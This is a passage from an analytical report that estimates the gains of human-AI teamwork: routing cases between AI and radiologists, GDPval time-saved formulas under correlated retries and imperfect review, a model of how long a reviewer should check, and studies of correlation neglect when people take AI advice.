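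Unlike the lay raters in the other studies, the radiologists were trained for the task and were more accurate than the AI overall, so their accuracy could fall on difficult scans and still exceed the AI's. The AI's scores were also informative. Its AUROC for telling cancers from normal scans was 0.951 over all scans and 0.982 on those it did not pass to a radiologist.

The choice of cases probably made the radiologists look stronger than they were. The data included only cancers detected by screening and left out those that both readers missed and that were found later. Those cancers are the hardest for people to detect, and if the AI was also unsure about them, it would have referred them to readers who then missed them. Leaving them out could therefore hide some of the shared difficulty that reduces the gain from routing. But the AI might have confidently detected some of them, which would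 have increased the gain. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept all of the AI's confident decisions. Vara, which developed the AI, funded the study.

Another system, CoDoC, learns when to use a diagnostic model's opinion and when to use the clinicians'. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) reports that it was more accurate than either clinicians or AI alone in screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop it, reports a 25% reduction in false positives on a large set of British mammograms, but describes the medical settings as hypothetical. Like the German study, this one tested the system on past cases rather than in a trial with doctors using it.

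Other schemes save work without detecting more cancers. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used an AI to score 122,969 past Norwegian examinations from 1 to 10. If two radiologists had read only the examinations scoring 6 or more, reading volume would have halved. The share of women recalled would have fallen from 3.2% to 2.6%, and the share with a cancer detected from 0.61% to 0.60%. The AI can only dismiss examinations in this scheme, so any extra detections would have to come from the radiologists. Detection could reach an estimated 0.63% if they caught the later-diagnosed cancers that at least one reader had originally flagged for discussion.

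All these results use decisions that radiologists made while reading the full stream of scans. In practice, radiologists would see only the referred scans, which could be harder on average or contain a higher proportion of cancers, and this might change their accuracy.

The most important number in such an estimate is the person's accuracy on deferred items. An analyst can check it with a small pilot that applies the routing rule to new items, not used to set the threshold, and has people answer only the ones it defers. In the worked example, measuring this accuracy to within five percentage points would take about 380 answers, each to a different item. The people in the pilot should have the same training, tools and workload as those who will do the job.

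## Estimating the time saved when a person reviews and retries a model's work

The person spends time reviewing every draft, including the good ones, so a model can be right often and still save little time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much time a professional would save by reviewing a model's work and trying again when it falls short. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations that require finished work, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. On 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

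The estimate uses four averages. An expert takes 404 minutes to do the task alone (H), and reviewing a draft takes 109 minutes (R). OpenAI's GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft (M), and graders preferred 39% of its drafts to the expert's work (the win rate, w).

Patwardhan and colleagues consider three workflows. If the expert uses the model's output without reading it, the speedup is H/M, or about 90. If the expert reviews one draft and redoes the task when the draft isn't good enough, then

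expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H.

For GPT-5 this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12. If the expert asks for up to n drafts before giving up, then

expected time = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)^n] / w + (1 − w)^n × H.

The fraction is the average number of drafts the expert reviews, and (1 − w)^n is the chance that all n fail. Two tries give a speedup of 1.21, and four give 1.32. The published figure of 1.39 is the limit for unlimited tries. In that case the expert never does the task, and the expected time is (M + R)/w, or 291 minutes. For GPT-4o, an older model that wins 12.5% of the time, the same limit is 0.46, so retrying until a draft succeeds would take more than twice as long as doing the work unaided.

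The inputs are rough. Experts reported their own working times, which other experts checked. The review time is how long graders took to compare finished pieces of work, but a reviewer on the job has no expert's version to compare with the draft. An appendix table gives the mean working time for the same 220 tasks as 9.49 hours, not 404 minutes (6.7 hours). With the longer time, the speedup would be 1.24 for one try and 1.96 for unlimited tries.

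Using averages also hides that win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Failures are therefore more common on the tasks that take longest to redo. In a hypothetical case, half the tasks take 100 minutes and have a 50% win rate, while the other half take 708 minutes and have a 28% win rate. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the speedup from one try is 1.03 instead of 1.12.

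### When a failed task tends to fail again

Patwardhan and colleagues write the formula for a single task with its own win rate, but the speedup of 1.39 comes from giving every attempt at every task the same 39% chance of success. If some tasks are harder for the model than others, a first failure makes a second more likely. In the extreme case, where a task that fails once always fails, the expert reviews two drafts on 61% of the tasks and still does those tasks by hand. Two tries then take 429 minutes, a speedup of 0.94, so the expert would be quicker without the model.

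Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same task, calculated in the same way as φ. By the joint error formula, both attempts fail at a rate of (1 − w)² + ρw(1 − w). Dividing by the chance that the first fails gives

P(second succeeds, given that the first failed) = w(1 − ρ).

A second try costs M + R, about 113.5 minutes, and saves 404 minutes if it succeeds. It therefore pays only if its chance of success is above 113.5/404, or 28.1%. With a win rate of 39%, this requires

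0.39 × (1 − ρ) > 0.281, so ρ < 0.28.

| ρ | Second draft succeeds after a failure | Average time with two tries | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 333 minutes | 1.21 |
| 0.28 | 28% | 360 minutes | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 381 minutes | 1.06 |
| 0.74 | 10% | 404 minutes | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0% | 429 minutes | 0.94 |

If the correlation between the model's errors on its first and second tries is above 0.28, an expert who wants to save time should stop after one try. Above 0.74, the two-try workflow is slower than working alone. For saving money, the threshold for stopping after one try is higher, about 0.38, because reviewing costs 24% as much as doing the task ($86 against $361) but takes 27% as long (109 minutes against 404).

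Ordinary differences in difficulty between tasks are enough to produce these correlations. If attempts are independent once the task is fixed, ρ equals the variance of the win rate across tasks divided by w(1 − w). For example, if the model wins 13% of the time on half the tasks and 65% on the other half, the win rate has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points and ρ is 0.28. Retrying without limit would then take 524 minutes on average, a speedup of 0.77 instead of 1.39, because the expert would review an average of nearly eight drafts for each hard task.

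The same differences help an expert who can recognise the hard tasks in advance. If the expert did those by hand and retried the model without limit on the others, the speedup would be 1.40. Anyone estimating the time saved therefore needs to state how the expert decides when to use the model and when to stop retrying.

In a footnote, Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their formula underestimates the time saved. They expect the win rate to rise after each attempt, because the professional adjusts the prompt to fix the errors, and the review time to fall as the professional learns the task. Either change could matter a lot. If the second review took half as long, a second try would save time at any ρ up to 0.63, even with the same prompt. But they measured neither change, and their formulas leave out the time spent writing prompts. GDPval's prompts already contain the full context of the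 task, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their length.

An analyst could use the benchmark's data to determine how strongly attempts correlate when the prompt stays the same, because the researchers collected three drafts per task from each model and had three graders judge each draft. The analyst would have to allow for disagreement between graders, who agreed only 71% of the time. If different graders judge two drafts, their disagreement makes the attempts look less correlated than they would to one expert who reviews both.

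### Evidence from repeated attempts

Repeated attempts by small models barely improve accuracy on estimation questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* used 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across questions. By the formula for effective votes, 30 such answers are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. Raising the temperature setting made the answers vary more but changed the error of their average by about 1% at most. Asking a model to revise its own earlier answer helped about as little.

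The study tested open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and no frontier models. Their reasoning modes were switched off, and the length of their answers was tightly limited. The revision test supplied no expert feedback, so it doesn't contradict the footnote in *GDPval*. An analyst can't put 0.906 straight into the formula for a second try, because it is a correlation between the sizes of numerical errors, and the formula needs a correlation between passes and failures.

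Chan and Allen (2026), in *HYPE-EDIT-1*, studied passes and failures directly, on 100 marketing and design tasks that ask a model to edit an image. Each model made ten attempts at each task, and a panel of five people passed or failed each result by majority vote. Chan and Allen then estimated a separate pass rate p for each task. With a limit of four attempts,

expected attempts = [1 − (1 − p)⁴] / p

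chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

They calculate these for each task and then average across tasks. A task the model never gets right counts as four attempts and no success, so its failures aren't hidden by an average pass rate.

OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 passed 61.2% of the time on one attempt and 70.3% within four. If every task had a pass rate of 61.2%, the second figure would be 97.7%. Counting the price of the images and 20 seconds of review for each, a successful edit cost $1.30, compared with $0.73 if every task had the average pass rate. A model that does better on one attempt can also fall behind when retries are allowed. Alibaba's Qwen model passed 45.4% of the time on one attempt and 57.4% within four, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 went from 34.4% to 59.9%.

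This report's rough estimate of ρ, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.8 for gpt-image-1.5 and between 0.3 and 0.45 for Seedream 4.5, the lowest of the seven models. All seven values are above 0.28, but that threshold comes from GDPval's long reviews and doesn't apply to an image that takes 20 seconds to check. Chan and Allen still assume that attempts within a task are independent, which they list as a limitation, but this is a much weaker assumption than giving every task the same pass rate.

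Failures don't always persist across retries, even on hard tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, so about 71% of its first-attempt failures remained unsolved after four attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so only about 7% of its first-attempt failures remained unsolved. A correlation between attempts measured on one model may therefore be badly wrong for its successor.

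### Errors that the reviewer lets through

The GDPval formulas also assume a perfect reviewer, who accepts every good draft and rejects every bad one. A real reviewer sometimes accepts a faulty draft (an escaped error). In a single review, the rate of escaped errors is a joint error rate, so it rises when the reviewer tends to miss faults on the same tasks where the model tends to make them.

Suppose the person in the earlier example with 800 easy and 200 hard items reviews the model's work and misses errors at the same rates. The reviewer then misses 40 of the model's 200 errors, instead of the 20 expected under independence, and so catches 80% instead of 90%.

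Retrying makes this worse, because each new draft is another chance to accept a faulty one. The next table uses GDPval's times and the two invented kinds of task, on which the model succeeds 13% and 65% of the time. Every draft that doesn't win counts as faulty, and the reviewer is assumed never to reject a good one.

| Reviewer | Speedup, one try | Escaped errors, one try | Speedup, unlimited tries | Escaped errors, unlimited tries |
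|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses no faults | 1.12 | 0% | 0.77 | 0% |
| Misses 10% on both kinds of task | 1.20 | 6.1% | 1.17 | 22.6% |
| Misses 18% on hard tasks, 2% on easy ones | 1.24 | 8.2% | 1.42 | 27.9% |

With unlimited tries, the reviewer whose accepted work is worst appears to save the most time. On a hard task, this reviewer keeps asking for drafts until one looks right, and more than half of the drafts that look right are faulty. The resulting speedup of 1.42 happens to be close to the published 1.39, but it comes from accepting faulty work. A simulation that records time but not the errors the reviewer misses would not show the difference between the two cases.

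Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very high in some fields. The estimate also ignores that the expert's own work may be faulty and that in many workplaces somebody would spend time reviewing it too. These two omissions bias the estimate against the model.

### Pricing the errors

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) argues that a figure for time saved means little without a count of the errors that the faster work let through. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

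For GDPval, Lijo replaces the single estimate for one try with a range. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert redoes a failed draft from scratch, which gives a speedup of 1.12. If failed drafts took no time to fix, the expert would spend only M + R, or 113.5 minutes, and the speedup would be 3.56. A more accurate model could not raise the speedup above 3.56 while every draft needs a 109-minute review.

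The true speedup is probably well inside the range, because many losing drafts are usable. When other experts rated the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, roughly 18% of all drafts, one try would give a speedup of about 2.2. With retries, however, the speedup can fall below 1.12, and even below 1, when failures persist. Lijo also notes that the range assumes perfect review.

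To weigh time against errors, Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the increase in escaped errors per task. The result, the break-even defect cost, is the time needed to fix an escaped error at which the tool's net saving is zero. Lijo applies it to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants given GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those working without GPT-4, but only 60.0% got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Dividing 11.5 minutes by 0.245 gives 47 minutes, so the tool saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to fix.

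The same measure can be applied to retries in the table's last row, assuming the expert's own work contains no errors. One try saves 77 minutes per task and breaks even if each escaped error leads to about 16 hours of lost time. Allowing unlimited tries saves another 43 minutes per task but adds almost 20 escaped errors per 100 tasks. The extra tries are worthwhile only if each escaped error leads to less than about 3.6 hours of lost time.

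### How long a reviewer should check

GDPval's formulas keep the review time fixed, but a reviewer can choose how carefully to read. In Lijo's model of checking, a reviewer who spends V minutes on a faulty draft finds the fault with probability

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time needed to find a fault. A fault costs r minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it escapes. A reviewer who minimises total expected time, including the cost of escaped errors, checks until the rate of escaped errors falls to

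q† = κ / (c − r).

If the model's error rate is below q†, checking isn't worth the time. With Lijo's example values of 5 minutes for κ, 10 for r and 600 for c, q† is about 0.85%. For a model that errs 10% of the time, the best checking time is about 12 minutes. Cutting the error rate to 1% reduces that to under a minute, but the rate of escaped errors stays at 0.85%. Under these assumptions, a more accurate model saves time but doesn't improve the final work until its error rate falls below q†.

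Trusting the model too much shortens the time spent on a task but loses time overall, because more errors escape. In the example, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per task, as long as the believed rate is still above q†. Once the extra escaped errors are counted, the same reviewer has a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

The rate of escaped errors stays constant only if κ is the same for every task. If the model's errors on hard tasks are also harder to find, the reviewer lets more of them through. Suppose κ is 10 minutes on a hard task where the model errs 10% of the time, but the reviewer assumes it is 5 and stops after 12 minutes. The rate of escaped errors is then 2.9%, more than three times the 0.85% the reviewer expects.

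Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from American companies' financial filings. Some briefs included a planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. In one comparison, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the instructions gave this rate, the reviewer missed no errors. When they said 3% instead, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. By the instructions' figures, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost an average of 135 minutes to missed errors. Adding a warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference.

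The reviewer's effort changed abruptly with the error rate, as the model of checking predicts. In 96% of the reviews where the instructions gave the true error rate, it checked either every line or none. It switched from no checking to full checking between error rates of 2% and 5%, near the point where a full check became worth its stated cost.

This supports the prediction that too much trust makes work faster and worse, but only for one AI reviewer that had the costs and an error rate in its instructions. A person has to guess at both, gets tired, and can look at a wrong figure without noticing it. The experiment also provides little evidence about shared blind spots. In the comparisons of stated error rates, the reviewer corrected the brief whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, so errors escaped only when it didn't look. Lijo had planted all the errors to control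 how common they were, and the model that wrote the drafts, Claude Haiku 5.5, made none of its own in 140 briefs. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the reviewer tended to miss the errors that the drafter tended to make.

### Higher win rates

GPT-5's 39% is out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives GDPval scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of the rise comes from counting ties as successes, whereas the 39% counts only wins. Counting ties arguably suits the formula better, since an expert can use a draft that is as good as their own work.

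Later scores on the same scale are harder to find. The results tables OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval, although *The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, December 2026) still uses gains on the benchmark to study which models businesses choose. Artificial Analysis runs models on the same 220 tasks for its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, but gives them Elo ratings based on blind pairwise comparisons. These ratings only rank the models, so they can't replace w in the formula.

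With a win rate of 84.9% and the other inputs unchanged, one try takes about 175 minutes, a speedup of 2.3, and the limit for unlimited tries is 3.0. A second try saves more time if ρ is below 0.67. The speedup with two tries is 2.9 if attempts are independent and 2.1 if failures always persist. Correlation between attempts therefore still changes the estimate, but it no longer determines whether the model saves time.

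Review time now matters most, since reading the draft takes 109 of the 175 minutes. The model's time may matter too. Briefly's report on GPT-5.2 quotes OpenAI as saying that the model did GDPval tasks more than 11 times as fast as experts. On a 404-minute task, that could mean up to 37 minutes per draft instead of 4.5. If GPT-5.5 took that long and the expert had nothing else to do while waiting, one try would give a speedup of 2.0.

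A higher win rate may not reduce escaped errors in proportion. Suppose 61% of a model's drafts are faulty and the reviewer misses 10% of those, so errors escape on 6.1% of tasks after one try. If a new model lowers the share of faulty drafts to 15.1% and the reviewer still misses 10% of them, errors escape on 1.5% of tasks. But if the new model avoids only faults that the reviewer would have caught, the escape rate stays at 6.1%, and the reviewer now misses 40% of the faulty drafts. An analyst who updates the win rate therefore also has to measure the reviewer's miss rate again, on drafts from the new model.

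## Allowing for a person who sees the model's answer first

Most of the correlations reported so far come from people who answered without seeing the model's output. In advice and review, the person sees that output before deciding, and can abandon a right answer for the model's convincing wrong one. These extra shared errors don't appear when people work alone, so a φ measured on unassisted people is too low for such teams.

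Simulated review has the same problem. An analyst may use recorded human answers to simulate review, counting a model's error as caught whenever the recorded answer was right. In Shi and colleagues' data, this method would count 36.7% of Sonnet's errors as caught, but raters who had seen Sonnet's suggestions were right on only 20.6% of the items Sonnet got wrong. Sonnet gets 347 of every 1,000 items wrong, so the simulation would report about 127 corrections, compared with about 71 by the raters who had seen its suggestions.

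### Raters with a model's help

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In the first, Top-N, Sonnet proposed up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, and the rater chose the final answer. The interface shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence in each, to discourage raters from just picking the one with the highest confidence. In the second, iterative subtask delegation (ISD), Gemini split the question into subtasks and answered those for which its confidence was high. The rater answered the rest and could edit Gemini's answers. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts further or drafted a final answer for the rater to review.

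The table compares three-person votes with each model over all 3,957 items. The joint error rates and φ values follow from the published accuracies.

| Model and condition | People right, model wrong on the item | People right, model right on the item | People right overall | Both wrong | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% | 22% | 0.39 |
| Sonnet, Top-N | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% | 28% | 0.62 |
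| Gemini, no help | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% | 23% | 0.41 |
| Gemini, ISD | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% | 29% | 0.68 |

People's average accuracy barely changed because two large effects nearly cancelled out. On items the model got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Top-N and 11.5 with ISD. With Top-N, that gain added 4.8 points to overall accuracy, but people also corrected fewer of the model's errors, which subtracted 5.6 points. With help, people's errors were about as correlated with the model's as Sonnet's and Gemini's were with each other.

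The changes in individual accuracy are more useful for simulating one reviewer. With each dataset weighted equally, individual accuracy with Top-N was 12.6 points lower on items the model got wrong and 10.7 points higher on items it got right. With ISD, it was 10.8 points lower on items the model got wrong and 17.5 points higher on items it got right.

Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people to conditions at random. The raters may therefore have differed between conditions in ways that affected their accuracy. The table also classifies items by the model's benchmark answer, which could differ from the advice people saw. On the FACTS and CulturalBench questions, the benchmarked models could search the web but the assistants could not. This probably helps explain why Top-N lowered accuracy on FACTS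 by 26.3 points.

The averages also combine very different results. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on the bias questions by more than 30 percentage points. On detailed plans for unsafe household-robot tasks, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with ISD, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

Showing raters alternatives did little to protect them when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong. In those cases, when another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one on Liars' Bench, and 16% on Attune. Raters can also accept a wrong answer despite having doubts, as happened on one Liars' Bench item. A trading agent had bought shares after insider tips, and its report disclosed that the tips had played a part. Three unassisted raters correctly judged the report not deceptive. Three others saw Sonnet's argument that it was deceptive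 and all agreed, although they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

Sonnet's confidence on that item was low enough for a threshold rule to send it to a person. The correction would then depend on whether the person had seen Sonnet's answer. A router gains little from a person who is right where the model is already right, because it usually keeps the model's answer on those items. When Shi and colleagues let the more confident party decide each item, most of the gains from help disappeared but some of the losses remained. On items the model got wrong, the routed answer was 7.2 points less accurate with Top-N than with unassisted raters. With ISD, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

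Help from a model can also lead people to make errors that the model didn't make. On one question about a Danish film director, Gemini's final answer was right, but the ISD interface showed raters only its subtasks. Each rater built on a different pre-filled fact and arrived at a different wrong director. A simulation that treats an advised person as someone who sometimes copies the model would miss these errors.

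### A model of how people use advice

A person who follows a model that is usually right will sometimes follow it into an error they would otherwise have corrected. To judge whether a person loses too many corrections this way, an analyst needs to know what good use of the advice would look like. Kong, Lyu and colleagues model this mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, for questions with two answers that are equally likely beforehand.

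Evidence in the model comes in small pieces called cues, such as a physical principle that bears on a mechanics question. Each cue is noisy but favours the right answer on average. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and each add up the evidence from their own cues. A party's capability, τ, grows with the number of cues it has. When it works alone, its accuracy is N(√(τ/2)), where N(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has.

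The person learns the AI's total, forms a weighted sum of the two totals, and answers according to its sign. Two traits determine the weights. The first is awareness, α, which runs from 0 to 1: the person behaves as if the overlap were αλ. The second is trust, β, which multiplies the weight on the AI's evidence and equals 1 for someone who neither discounts nor inflates it. With τ_H for the person's capability and τ_A for the AI's,

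weight on own evidence = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

weight on AI's evidence = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A).

A person with zero awareness shows correlation neglect. They treat the AI's evidence as entirely new and count the shared part twice.

Suppose the person and the AI are each right 80% of the time and trust is 1. The two weights are then equal, and

team's accuracy = N(0.84 × √[2/(1 + λ)]).

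The team is right 88.3% of the time with no overlap in evidence, 83.4% at an overlap of 0.5 and 80% when the evidence is identical. At an overlap of 0.5, the errors that the person and the model make when working alone have a correlation (φ) of about 0.29.

Awareness of the correlation makes no difference to accuracy in this case. A fully aware person multiplies both totals by 1/(1 + λ), and a person with correlation neglect leaves them unchanged. Both people weight the two totals equally, so the sum has the same sign. But correlation neglect does make a person overconfident. If both totals give odds of 4 to 1 and come from the same cues, the right confidence is 80%, but a person who multiplies the odds gets 16 to 1, or 94%. A routing rule that uses the person's stated confidence would then rely too much on their answers.

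The same case provides a benchmark for lost corrections. With no overlap, a person working alone is right on 80% of the items the AI gets wrong. When the person sees the AI's evidence and weighs it perfectly, that figure falls to 61%, but the person is right on 95% of the items the AI gets right. φ between the person's final answers and the AI's rises from 0 to 0.43, even though the team is 8.3 points more accurate than either member. A higher φ after advice therefore does not by itself show misuse. The raters in Shi and colleagues' study did much worse than this benchmark because they gave up many corrections for little or no gain.

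### When the person, the team or the AI does best

Correlation neglect affects accuracy when the person and the AI differ in capability. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 69% of the time, using only cues the person already has. A person fully aware of this ignores the AI and stays at 80%. A person with correlation neglect and a trust of 1 drops to 78.6%, the lowest accuracy possible in this model for that person at that level of trust. With a trust of 2, accuracy can fall to 76.7%. Neglect can also make the team less accurate than a stronger AI working alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the overlap is 0.4, the team with correlation neglect scores 89.0%, one percentage point below the AI.

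Kong and colleagues derive the boundaries between the regions where the person alone, the team, and the AI alone are each most accurate. The next table applies their formulas to a person who is right 80% of the time and neglects correlation. It uses two values for trust: 1, and the 0.285 they estimated from real workers.

| Overlap | Trust | Person alone is best if the AI's accuracy is | Team is best if the AI's accuracy is | AI alone is best if its accuracy is |
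|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | never | below 97.9% | above 97.9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | never | below 85.8% | above 85.8% |
| 0.9 | 1 | below 77.4% | 77.4% to 80.8% | above 80.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.285 | never | below 87.5% | above 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.285 | never | below 82.8% | above 82.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.285 | below 67.7% | 67.7% to 80.4% | above 80.4% |

More overlap narrows the range in which the team is best. Low trust limits the harm from a weak, redundant AI, but it also lets a less capable AI alone beat the team. Raising trust to 1 therefore doesn't always help a person who neglects correlation.

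A more capable AI can make the team worse when λ is above 1 − β/2. At an overlap of 0.9 and a trust of 1, improving the AI from useless to 67% accuracy lowers the team's accuracy from 80% to 79%. This happens because a useless AI reports even odds, which the person can't double-count, while a slightly better one mostly repeats evidence the person already has. With further improvement, the team returns to 80% when the AI reaches 77.4%.

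These losses are small, so correlation neglect alone is unlikely to explain drops as large as those on some of Shi and colleagues' tasks. The model assumes that the AI reports its evidence with correct confidence and that seeing the AI's answer doesn't change the person's own evidence. But a real AI can give a confident argument for a wrong answer, and a person who reads it first may never look for evidence of their own.

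### Numerical estimates

Correlation neglect does more damage when the task is to estimate a number. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, an earlier paper by the same group, write the benefit of advice as

realised gain = value of the AI's new information − cost of using it badly.

The first term is how much an ideal user would gain from the advice over working alone. The second is how far the real user falls short of the ideal one. Advice does harm when this shortfall is larger than the gain.

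Suppose the person starts with some prior knowledge of the quantity, and that this knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence are equally precise. With an overlap of 0.8, the average squared error is 0.500 for either party alone, 0.474 for an ideal user of both, and 0.511 for a person with correlation neglect. Ideal use of both sources reduces the error by 0.026, but neglect adds 0.037 to that ideal error. Neglect was harmless in the yes-or-no case with equally capable parties, but here the size of the estimate matters as well as its direction. The person treats agreement as independent confirmation and moves too far from the prior estimate.

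In this framework, even a very weak AI helps a neglectful person if less than half of its evidence overlaps with theirs. If more than half overlaps, the AI helps only above a minimum capability. In the example, once the overlap passes 0.75, the team is never better than both of its members, however capable the AI is.

A medical example adapted from Amin and colleagues shows the double-counting. One patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If both flags always come from the same feature of the same scan, the second adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the flags as independent will put it at 83.1%.

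### Estimates from ChatBench

To estimate these quantities, Kong and colleagues used data from *ChatBench* (2025), an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. It randomly assigned each worker to OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues analyzed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers who first answered alone and stated their confidence, then used the AI and answered again. They included only pairs in which the AI recommended a definite option.

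Workers' accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI help. Workers with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, so this team falls in the region where the AI alone does best. Workers with Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference too small to show which did better.

In the published counts, GPT-4o's recommendation was wrong in about 135 cases, and the worker's final answer was right in 51 of them (38%). For Llama, it was right in 74 of 221 (33%). A simulated reviewer with the workers' average unassisted accuracy, and errors independent of the AI's, would have been right in about 61% of these cases. Some of that gap must come from seeing the AI's advice and some from questions that were hard for both, but the published figures don't separate the two.

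Kong and colleagues estimate trust at 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the ideal weight. A second method gives 0.254. Distrust may explain only part of this low weight, because workers had less information than the analysis uses. The analysis measures the AI's evidence by its accuracy over up to 50 attempts at the same question, while the worker saw only one conversation and couldn't know how reliable the AI was on that question. The estimate ranges from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on how the analysis treats questions the AI always got right or always got wrong.

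They then simulated a better-calibrated worker with a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's, using the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question. When the worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the rule followed GPT-4o 92% of the time, compared with 70% for real workers, and raised overall accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the real workers. The workers could read Llama's reasoning, which the rule didn't use, and that may have helped them spot its mistakes.

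The data provide little information about how aware workers were of the overlap. One method estimates awareness at 0.315 and the other at 1, the highest value allowed. The methods also give different estimates of the overlap itself. The first gives 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, while the second gives 0.07 and 0.13. Kong and colleagues prefer the second because it estimates overlap directly from the two parties' evidence. By that method, overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and zero in moral reasoning.

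Kong and colleagues reject an awareness of exactly zero, but one of their three arguments shows only that the overlap is positive, not that workers noticed it. If the overlap is around 0.1, awareness has little effect on accuracy. When a person who is 80% accurate works with an AI that is 90% accurate, completely neglecting that overlap lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 points, while lowering trust from 1 to 0.285 reduces it by about 3.6 points. An analyst simulating a similar team should therefore put more effort into measuring how often people follow the AI than into measuring awareness.

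### Keeping the person's judgement independent

One way to help people without showing them the model's conclusion is to show them only evidence. In fact-checking, Jain and colleagues found that showing the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict made raters rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quotations led to more appropriate trust. The 13-point gain in accuracy on the deferred sentences came from this evidence-only version.

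Breaking a task into parts can also help, if the person answers the parts. Xu and colleagues compared this with showing people the model's two most likely answers, using the 122 items their model was least confident about. Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on items the model got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Subtasks that people answered without seeing the model's answers did not produce this imbalance. In Shi and colleagues' ISD condition, people had no subtasks to answer in 86.5% of CulturalBench sessions.

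Pre-filled subtasks can present a model's verdict as if it were analysis. On one Attune item, three unassisted raters all preferred the first of two replies, as the original user had. Gemini's subtasks asked which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and Gemini had answered both questions with the second reply. All three raters who saw these answers chose the second reply, and most took longer than the unassisted raters. Extra time on a task is therefore weak evidence of independent checking. Shi and colleagues found that, across their datasets, large increases in completion time did not consistently bring higher accuracy.

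Both papers on correlation neglect suggest changing the model instead, by training it to supply what people miss, but neither tests this. In their framework, such training can improve the team's performance even if the model's own accuracy stays the same.

Shi and colleagues also propose having people commit to an answer before they see the model's, but did not test this. The ChatBench workers in Kong and colleagues' analysis all answered first, and the φ between their final answers and the model's recommendations was still about 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Llama, calculated from the published counts. Answering first evidently doesn't keep final answers independent. ChatBench also includes a condition in which people go straight to the AI, so an analyst could compare the two to find out how much answering first changes.

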